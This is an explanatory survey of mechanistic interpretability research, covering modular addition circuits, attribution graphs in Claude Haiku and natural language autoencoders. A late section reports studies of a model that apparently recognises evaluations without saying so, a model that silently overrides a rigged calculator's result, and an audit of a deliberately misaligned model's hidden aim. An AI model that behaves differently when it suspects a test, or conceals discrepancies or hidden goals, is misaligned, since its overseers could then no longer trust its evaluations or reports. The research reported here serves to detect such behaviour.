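When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. With one circle, the network was right on 32.8% of pairs and failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it was right on 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference in this way.

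This limited the scope of the first explanation, because evidence from one network may not apply to a similar one that adds just as well. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from constant to ordinary, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched closer to ordinary attention. Some networks seemed to use both.

Zhong and colleagues' explanation of the Pizza algorithm also had a gap, because they only partly explained how the MLP doubles the angle. They noted that |cos t| − |sin t|, which a few neurons can calculate, is close to cos 2t. The match is rough (at 22.5 degrees the two values are 0.54 and 0.71), and trained networks did something more complicated. For one network, they put the weights of 44 neurons into a formula and plotted it, and the curve closely followed a wave with twice the frequency. The plot shows that the neurons double the angle,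 but not why their weights have this effect.

### Neurons as sample points

Yip and colleagues found the reason in a constant-attention network with 512 neurons. Almost every neuron responds mainly to one frequency. Apart from a scaling factor, its input is cos(x + φ), where x = w(a + b)/2 is half the angle we want and φ is a phase that differs from neuron to neuron. The neuron's effect on the score for c is also a wave, and its phase is almost exactly 2φ. If we write y for wc, each neuron adds

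r · ReLU(cos(x + φ)) · cos(2φ + y)

to the score, where r is the neuron's overall strength and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

A sum like this is how one estimates the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with r as its width and the rest of the expression as its height. The exact area is

∫ ReLU(cos(x + φ)) cos(2φ + y) dφ = (2/3) cos(2x − y)

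with φ running from −π to π. Since 2x − y is w(a + b − c), the sum gives the score that the third step needs. We can derive the identity as follows:

1. Let θ = x + φ. Then 2φ + y = 2θ − (2x − y). The curve repeats every full turn, so θ can also run from −π to π.
2. Expand cos(2θ − (2x − y)) as cos 2θ cos(2x − y) + sin 2θ sin(2x − y).
3. ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the sine part adds up to zero. This leaves cos(2x − y) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ.
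4. ReLU(cos θ) is zero unless θ is between −π/2 and π/2. In that range, cos θ cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), which integrates to ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

The last step is where the angle doubles. Any repeating curve is a sum of waves, and for this one

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − (2/15π) cos 4θ + …

The neuron receives only the wave cos θ, and neither it nor any other neuron multiplies a by b. Cutting off the wave's negative half creates other waves, including the second harmonic, cos 2θ. The output weights then select this harmonic, and the other waves cancel when we add up neurons with different phases.

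A network with only five neurons shows how this works. Let a + b and c both be 0, so that x and y are 0:

| Phase φ | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 72° | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |

The products add up to 0.5. Each rectangle is 2π/5 wide, so the estimated area is 0.628, compared with an exact value of 0.667. For a c on the opposite side of the circle, the estimate is −0.628.

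### What the integral predicts

The identity explains why the output phase has to be twice the input phase. If the two were equal, the weights would pick out cos θ instead, and the scores would depend on half the angle. If the output phase were three times the input phase, the scores would be zero, because the series has no cos 3θ term. The identity also predicts larger errors when the phases are bunched together, because the rectangles then approximate parts of the curve badly.

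In the main network, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks in total. In 100 of them, every neuron except a few nearly constant ones had the same main frequency in its input and output. Of these 100, 78 closely matched the doubled phase at all their frequencies, so the integral describes most of them well.

The analysis also solved a puzzle about opposite numbers. The main network was supposed to use the Pizza algorithm, but the Clock formula fitted its scores better (R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86). Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into two parts:

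ReLU(u) = ½|u| + ½u

The scores from the first part followed the Pizza formula almost perfectly. The second part passes its input on unchanged, and most neurons also receive a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, w(a − b) is half a turn and −cos(w(a − b)) is 1. The extra term therefore helps the right answer most where averaging gives no help. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles with doubled frequencies and guessed that they compensate for this weakness, but thought they were unimportant by the end of training.

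### Shorter proofs from better explanations

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how much of a network an explanation covers. A researcher writes a program that takes a network's weights and outputs a number, then proves that, for any weights, the network's true accuracy is at least that number. The proof's length is roughly the amount of calculation the program needs. A good explanation should allow a short proof of high accuracy.

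They tried this on a simpler task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The network had one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one, and copies what it attends to. These are averages for 151 trained networks:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
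| The division of the network into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how the head ranks numbers by size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The proofs become shorter because knowing how the head works lets us check many inputs at once. If the head gives much more weight to large numbers, we can test only the worst combination of small ones. When we don't understand a part, we can either run it on every input, which makes the proof long, or assume that its effect is always as harmful as possible, which weakens the guarantee. The accuracies in the last column fall because the explanation is only approximately true, and we have to assume the worst about every deviation. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

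Yip and colleagues applied the idea to the MLP in their modular addition network. Without an explanation, checking the MLP means running its input weights on all 3,481 pairs, which takes about 228 million multiplications. They wanted a check that goes through the weights once and the pairs once, which takes about 69,000 steps. The integral makes this possible because the curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from its sample point, for any a, b and c. Adding up these errors, plus a small allowance for phases that are not exactly doubled, proves that the sum differs from the integral by at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size.

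The 70% bound improves on the 100% error that could come from assuming that the MLP outputs zero. But it is far above the actual error of 3% to 5%, and it does not prove that the right answer always gets the highest score. Yip and colleagues say the bound is loose because they don't fully understand how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. The difference between 5% and 70% therefore measures what their explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging any causal-mechanistic explanation, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

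### One algorithm or two?

More recently, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) disputed whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

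McCracken and colleagues explain why networks need so few frequencies by proving that the number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above all others by a tenth of the maximum score. The theory is deliberately abstract. They compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, so a network can fit it whether it multiplies or averages. Their account complements the integral, which describes how the neurons carry out one of these steps.

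Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally. The inputs to the MLP's neurons would lie on the edge of a circle if attention had added the angles, and would fill a disc if it had averaged the points. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in both kinds of network, including the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues published, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance. They also proved that the inputs must form a disc if each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b with the same phase, and found that the phases nearly always match in both kinds of network.

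If they are right, the integral may also describe the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The good fit of formulas with products is compatible with this, because a neuron that only clips a wave would look much like one that multiplies. When a − b is fixed, a neuron in a Pizza network receives a single wave, and the first two waves in the series for ReLU(cos θ) account for 99% of the variance in its output.

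But a shared disc doesn't show that the networks are the same in every respect. Zhong and colleagues had measured whether a small change to the vector for a affects the scores in the same way as a small change to the vector for b. The similarity was 99% in the Pizza model and 33% in the Clock model, and the disc alone doesn't explain this difference. One could fix the attention in a trained Clock model at one half. If the model still adds correctly, it doesn't need attention to multiply.

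In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition. This is a fair description of the scores, whichever account of the attention and neurons is correct.

### What remains unexplained

Many networks that add correctly fit none of the detailed accounts. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. It is also unclear why training settles on particular frequencies, which vary with the random starting point.

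Modular addition is an unusually favourable case. Researchers know the right answer for every input and can run the network on all of them to check an explanation. The network performs no other task, and its waves happen to produce an integral that we can solve exactly. Nanda and colleagues still had to do a lot of work by hand, and they expected larger models to be harder to explain because they use more and bigger circuits. Yip and colleagues say their own approach needs automated tools before it can be useful in practice.

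Compact proofs also give weaker guarantees as they involve more parts of a network. In their one-layer network, Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately before multiplying them. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst-case combination of these errors was large enough to make the proof's guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. A large language model multiplies far more matrices, and nobody can run it on every possible text instead.

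## Gaps in explanations of large language models

Nobody has described every step by which a large language model answers even a simple question. Researchers usually explain one answer at a time, using units they have built themselves because the model's neurons respond to so many unrelated things. For example, they might say that "Dallas" activates "Texas", and that "Texas" and "capital" together produce "Austin". Some of these verbs stand for operations that the researchers can describe, while others are still filler terms.

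### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to copy a language model's activations by way of a long list of units, only a few of which may be active at once. For an activation vector h, it computes

a = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Da + c

and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty for active units. Each row of E determines what a unit detects, and the matching column of D is the feature direction that the unit adds to the copy. The list is usually much longer than h, to allow for superposition.

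Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which redescribes a state, a transcoder approximates a calculation by predicting an MLP's output from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a cross-layer version, in which each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained one with 30 million units on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. On average, 235 units were active at each token, and the normalised error was 21.7%. When they replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of test prompts.

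### What a label leaves out

The training objective rewards accurate copying with few units. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that units no person could understand would meet this objective equally well. Somebody has to label the units afterwards, normally by reading the texts on which each is most active and the tokens whose scores it raises. With millions of units, researchers often use a language model for this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an automated system that writes and scores labels.

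Researchers often score a unit's label by how well it predicts when the unit fires on new text. Šekrst and Geld note that this can't distinguish a label for what the unit does from a label for something that merely correlates with it. Ameisen and colleagues made this kind of mistake when studying Haiku's arithmetic. They took one unit to mean "the sum ends in 5", based on what came after it fired in ordinary texts, but it responded to sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Both labels predict that the unit fires on 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one predicts that it fires on 37 + 58. The researchers could correct the mistake because they could check the units on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can check every relevant input for the units involved in refusing a request, for example.

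The wrong label would also have hidden the step between the digits and their sum, which units for particular pairs of digits carry out. This step is needed because a unit that takes the two digits directly as input cannot, in general, detect their sum. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although neither makes 5. A linear probe cannot decode an XOR for the same reason.

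When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the units for "ends in 6" on the prompt "36+59=", Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 as the final digits. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. They advise against reading much into such figures.

Labels can also be too broad. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no unit that was active on all of them. The label "say 'during'" therefore covers a family of units that each do something narrower.

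### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these units to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The researchers first replaced Haiku's MLPs with the transcoder. To make this replacement model match Haiku on the prompt, they added error terms equal to the difference between the MLPs' actual outputs and the transcoder's predictions. They also copied the attention patterns from Haiku's run and held them fixed. The activations and output then match exactly, but only because the researchers added the difference, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

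Fixing the attention patterns (and the rescaling between layers) makes the effect of one unit on another a simple product:

contribution of unit s to unit t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ measures how well the direction that s writes, after any attention heads in between have moved it, matches the direction that t reads. The contributions to a unit, including those from error terms, add up to its input. An attribution graph shows the units as nodes and the contributions as arrows. It can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers removed the less important parts and grouped similar units by hand.

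In the simplified graph, the Dallas units activate Texas units, and the units for "capital" activate others that promote saying a capital. Both groups then activate units that promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to "Austin" operates alongside this two-step route.

To find out whether Haiku itself works like this, the researchers intervened on its activations. When they suppressed the Dallas units, the Texas units weakened and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" units, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the California units. When they replaced the Texas units with these while running the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

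| Statement | What supports it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku represents Texas | Swapping in California units gives "Sacramento" | What else the Texas units respond to and affect |
| "Dallas" activates "Texas" | Suppressing the Dallas units weakens the Texas units | How Haiku's MLPs get from the city to the state |
| Heads carry the information to the last token | The arrows pass through attention heads | Why the heads attended where they did |
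| "Texas" and "capital" produce "Austin" | Suppressing either group weakens the "Austin" units | Whether Haiku's neurons combine them as the transcoder's units do |

The first row has the strongest support. The swap tested a specific prediction, and the answer came from Haiku, not the replacement model. Šekrst and Geld accept that this makes the test partly independent of the transcoder, although the units the researchers manipulated still belong to it.

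The evidence about effects between units is weaker. In these experiments the researchers held activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects on units before that layer had to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues call this agreement trivial and rely mainly on the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether changes to the replacement model had the same effects as changes to the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

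The transcoder may also simplify the sequence of steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen units activating a Denmark unit, then Copenhagen and Denmark units reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version collapsed a chain of seven Copenhagen steps into units in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model does pass the information back and forth, the graph is wrong about how the model reaches Denmark.

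Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They acknowledge that the published cases are therefore a selected sample. Error terms sometimes leave a behavior unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at those letters were error terms, so they could not connect the refusal to anything in the request.

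### Why the heads attend where they do

Taking attention as given can leave out the step that needs explaining. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original kind of graph, which takes attention as given, shows an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the heads attended to that word rather than another.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied part of the answer four months later. If x is the vector at the position that a head attends from and y is the vector at the position it attends to, the head's score is xᵀMy, where M combines its query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder rewrites x and y as sums of feature directions u and v with strengths a and b. The score then splits into one term for each pair of directions, apart from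 bias and error terms:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀMvⱼ)

The largest terms show which pairs of properties drew the head's attention. In the "Aunt Sally" example, heads that attend from a name to the title before it first copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally". Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because this information marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the mark from what these later heads could match, Haiku gave common names for aunts instead.

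Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" direction with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that Haiku retrieves the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question, a step that someone could easily have guessed and wrongly used to fill the gap in the explanation. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, also without first calculating the answer.

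Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War by attending to the option that carries a "correct answer" direction, and moving this direction to another option changes the answer to that option. But most of what makes 1945 count as correct is in the error terms, so it remains unexplained. The method used by Kamath and colleagues explains a head's score for each position separately, so researchers must still work out by hand why one position scored higher than the others. Because the method uses sparse autoencoders in place of transcoders, the contributions that pass through MLPs are also no longer simple products.

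### Counting characters to break a line

In some documents, every line has roughly the same maximum length. A person can see when the next word won't fit, but a language model receives only tokens, which carry no explicit character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Haiku predicts where such lines end. In its main example, lines have up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so Haiku predicts a line break.

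Attribution graphs revealed a rough sequence in which Haiku tracks how many characters are in the line so far, compares that count with the line's width, and compares the space left with the length of the next word. At this stage, "tracks" and "compares" were filler terms, which name a step without explaining how it works. The researchers then replaced them with geometric descriptions of how the model carries out these steps.

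Haiku represents the count as a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance among these averages. Ten of the units they had trained divide the curve between them, each responding to a range of counts, much as a rat's place cells divide up a path. A linear probe predicted the count very well (R² of 0.985), even though the model does not store it along a straight line.

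The counting happens mostly in the first two layers. A typical head attends only to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. A token has about four characters on average, so a head that makes this change between the 5th and the 15th token can signal a count of about 20 characters before the change and about 60 after it. The head also corrects for unusually long or short tokens. No single head gives a precise count, but the sum of five heads in the first layer predicts it with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

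To see how a head compares the count with the width, imagine that the curve is a circle. Put a count i at angle iθ and a width k at angle kθ. If the head's query and key matrices turn the count by a further angle dθ, the score is

cos((i + d − k)θ)

which is highest when exactly d characters are left. The real curve is more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that "twist" one curve against the other in this way, so they attend to the last line break when the current line is nearly full. This also explains why the model needs a curve. If it stored each count as a single number, a head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep rising with no peak near the end of the line.

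One such head would give similar outputs for 5 and for 17 remaining characters. Haiku combines several heads with different values of d, and the sum of their outputs separates all the distances that matter.

For the last comparison, Haiku keeps the space left (r) and the length of the next word (n) in directions that are nearly at right angles. The word is too long when n − r is positive, which a single unit can calculate from a weighted sum. On real text, a boundary of this kind separated line breaks from other tokens fairly well (an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

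The researchers also changed the count inside Haiku by replacing the part of the activations in the six dimensions with the average for a different count, and the model's line breaks shifted accordingly. They also used the mechanism to find unexpected errors. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark a starting point in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, even though the line's length stayed the same. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect, and those with large effects were mostly related to code.

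Unlike the Dallas explanation, this one specifies an operation for nearly every verb. It still doesn't explain how Haiku determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, how it handles words of several tokens, or how it predicts the next word. For next-word prediction, the researchers relied on labelled units.

The researchers could vary the count and the width exactly, and the task is common in the training data of models of all sizes. Even with these advantages, their first attempts with probes and patching failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The units were a better starting point, but dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks until tests on artificial text showed how they differed. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports a similar problem with automatic labels, which fail to describe some units that respond to position.

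The geometry is not universal. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for it in three open models. They found similar curves for quantities the model could calculate from the tokens themselves, but less orderly results for quantities that required combining information across positions or extracting it from meaning.

### "The MLP stores the fact"

The arrow from Dallas to Texas represents a recalled fact, but the graph does not show how the model recalls it, so it does not show that an MLP stores the fact. That explanation may seem natural because causal tracing had suggested that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject.

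In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to replace the word "stores" with an account of what individual neurons do. They chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, and isolated five MLP layers from a trained language model. These layers take in the combined vectors for an athlete's name and produce a vector that represents the sport linearly, with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. The researchers therefore knew the lookup's input, output and location. They ruled out some simple hypotheses about how the neurons perform the lookup but did not find out how they do it, and they judged the ambitious version of the project mostly a failure.

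A toy lookup shows why knowing the neurons' activations may not help much. Three neurons each fire for two of three players. When they fire, A and B each add 1 to the score for basketball over baseball, and C subtracts 2:

| Player | A fires | B fires | C fires | Score | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | Basketball |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | −1 | Baseball |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | −1 | Baseball |

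The network gets every answer right, but no single neuron stores a fact. Neuron A also pushes towards basketball for a baseball player, and ablating A or B alone changes no answer. We can still read the lookup from the table because the table has only nine entries. With thousands of neurons and athletes, the same kind of description would be correct but about as large as the network.

This may be due more to the task than to the method. Modular addition follows a rule that a network can learn and researchers can find. But knowing one athlete's name and sport doesn't help predict another athlete's sport, except where a rule of thumb happens to work. For purely memorised facts, there may be no meaningful steps between the name and the sport to find.

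The explanation "the MLP stores the fact" also omits that recall involves more than one lookup. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add together to favour the right answer. When an 18-layer model smaller than Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path promotes sports in general and another promotes basketball. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either path greatly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other path.

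In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. They constructed MLPs that output a given set of facts without retraining, which shows in full detail how an MLP could store facts. In Craver's terms this is a how-possibly model, because it doesn't show whether trained models store facts the same way.

### Translating activations into English

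A trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand an attribution graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, offer something much quicker to read. They adapt two copies of a language model. The first, the verbaliser V, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises

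loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

and the researchers report the share of variance explained,

1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. Their systems for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised it for drifting from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly lowered the score, so the two copies do not seem to rely on a hidden code. However, a property can be fully available while accounting for little of the variance, as in the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues studied, so a description could omit such a property with little effect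 on the score.

Anthropic wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its announcement of the method, that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". In the technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more cautious and call the verbaliser a black box that might infer things the activation does not contain. Researchers have long had the same worry about powerful probes, and here the probe is a whole language model. The verbaliser's descriptions also contain fabrications, such as quotations that are not in the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and treat them as hypotheses to test.

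Their first test used a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues had found that when Haiku continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it already represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it starts the second line. In the larger model Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus, but this worked consistently on Haiku at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan.

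The edit shows that the activation can influence the rhyme. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt offered Opus a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edited descriptions contained no answer, which suggests the edit changed something earlier in the process. The setting is fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

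### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that the reconstruction score tests whether a description identifies an activation, when it should test whether the description explains what the activation does. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how Texas contributes to the answer. If a reconstructor recovered the same vector from both, they would get the same score, even though the first is the better explanation. A false account of what the activation does could score just as well if the reconstructor produced a vector close to the original from its wording.

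Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the input text harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the topic. The experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing with the information. During training, reconstruction improved while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The objection seems right about the score, although the method's developers do not base their case for the method on the score.

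The researchers checked several descriptions by other means. In one example, they gave Opus a calculator rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this. Units for "ends in 91" were active while Opus read the problem, and it attended more strongly to its own answer than to the calculator's. In another example, an early version of Opus answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

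Descriptions of what a model suspects are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often descriptions suggested that Opus believed it was being tested. They found this in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was lower in ordinary use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of a test and fell when they steered it away, and it tended to fall when they made test questions more realistic.

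These results show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or an exam format would behave the same way, so saying that the model "believes that it is being tested" goes beyond the evidence. Researchers could try to separate these possibilities by having real users paste in exam-style questions, or by hiding a test in an ordinary conversation and telling the model about the test.

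The same difficulty affects the search for hidden aims. Researchers used an automated investigator to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly. With the descriptions, it could identify the cause even without access to the training data. The researchers could check its answer because they had planted the aim themselves. A commercial model has no known answer to check against, so researchers would need to test a plausible description of a hidden aim with interventions before they could say that the model pursues that aim.

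## What a complete mechanistic explanation would specify

After his warning about filler terms, Craver gives a checklist for distinguishing a complete mechanistic explanation from a sketch or a guess. It covers the phenomenon, the parts, their activities and their organisation. He wrote it with nerve cells in mind and calls it preliminary, but every item has a counterpart in a neural network.

### The behaviour and its failures

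An explanation can go wrong before anyone looks inside the network if researchers describe only part of its behaviour. Craver wants a description of the nerve impulse to include what triggers it, what prevents it, what changes its size or speed, how it behaves under laboratory conditions that no animal would meet, and what side effects it has. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin blocks the sodium channels, and someone who understands the mechanism should be able to explain why this stops the impulse.

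By this standard, "Haiku breaks lines at the right width" is a poor description of a phenomenon. A better one would add that the earlier lines have to be about equally long, and that inserting "@@" disrupts the prediction. Two possible mechanisms may make the same predictions on all ordinary text and differ only in such cases.

Side effects can also help distinguish between rival explanations. Suppose a network answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but always slightly raises the score of "Bordeaux" too. "Bordeaux" never has the highest score, so an explanation that ignores it can still predict every answer. But we would expect the small rise if the word "France" boosts everything French, and it would be hard to explain if the network looked up the pair "France, capital" in one step.

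### Real parts and convenient fictions

The parts in a mechanistic explanation must be real. Craver remarks that no journal would publish an explanation of the nerve impulse that used parts made of Swiss cheese, however well the model reproduced the voltage. A real part has a stable set of properties, and several independent methods can detect it. Experimenters can use it to change other things. It exists under the conditions that the explanation is about, and it makes a difference to the phenomenon.

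A network's attention heads clearly exist, because its designers built them in. Feature directions are less certain, because a method picks each one out of infinitely many, and a transcoder's units belong to a separate network. Independent evidence therefore matters more for feature directions and transcoder units than for heads. It would help, for example, if a probe and a sparse autoencoder trained on different texts found the same direction. Such agreement is easy to overrate, though, because both methods read the same network's activations and both look for directions.

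*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) draws a warning from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that predicted the emotional situations, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so it is worth running a method on an untrained copy of the network before believing what it finds in the trained one. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to state how uncertain an explanation is and to test it against a specific alternative.

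Under Craver's requirement about conditions, an explanation of what the network does by itself should leave out a direction that affects the output only at ten times its normal maximum, and a path that stays inactive until somebody patches it. An explanation of steering may mention both.

### Operations in the right order

Like Woodward, Craver requires that if one part acts on another, changing the first should change the second. A reliable pairing of input and output is not enough to count as an activity.

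An explanation can pass that test and still be incomplete. We can use Snell's law to predict how far a laser beam will bend when we change the angle at which it enters a piece of glass, but the law doesn't explain why light bends. Many findings about networks have the same limitation. For example, "suppressing the Dallas units weakens the Texas units" is true and useful, but it doesn't specify the operation that gets from the city to the state.

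Finally, a complete explanation would specify how the parts are organised, since rearranging a mechanism's parts usually disturbs the whole. For a transformer, this means giving the layer and token position of each step and the route by which its result reaches the next one. The layer matters because a step can't use information that is computed after it. Othello-GPT, for example, sometimes computes the board state only after it has selected a move. Craver says that a mechanism's behaviour is never just the sum of what its parts do, but some behaviours of language models come close. When a model recalls a fact, for example, separate paths add their contributions to the same score. An explanation of such a case should specify that the contributions add up, since readers would otherwise expect each step to depend on the one before.

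A reader can put the checklist to a paper about a network as a series of questions:

1. Which behaviour does the paper explain, on which inputs, and compared with what other output?
2. When does the behaviour fail or change, and could the explanation have predicted this?
3. Does the same method find equally good components in an untrained network?
4. Has a second method, with different assumptions, found the same components?
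5. Do the components take the values in question on ordinary inputs, with nobody intervening?
6. For every verb, what goes in, what operation does the component apply, and what comes out?
7. At which layers and token positions do the steps happen, and what carries information between them?
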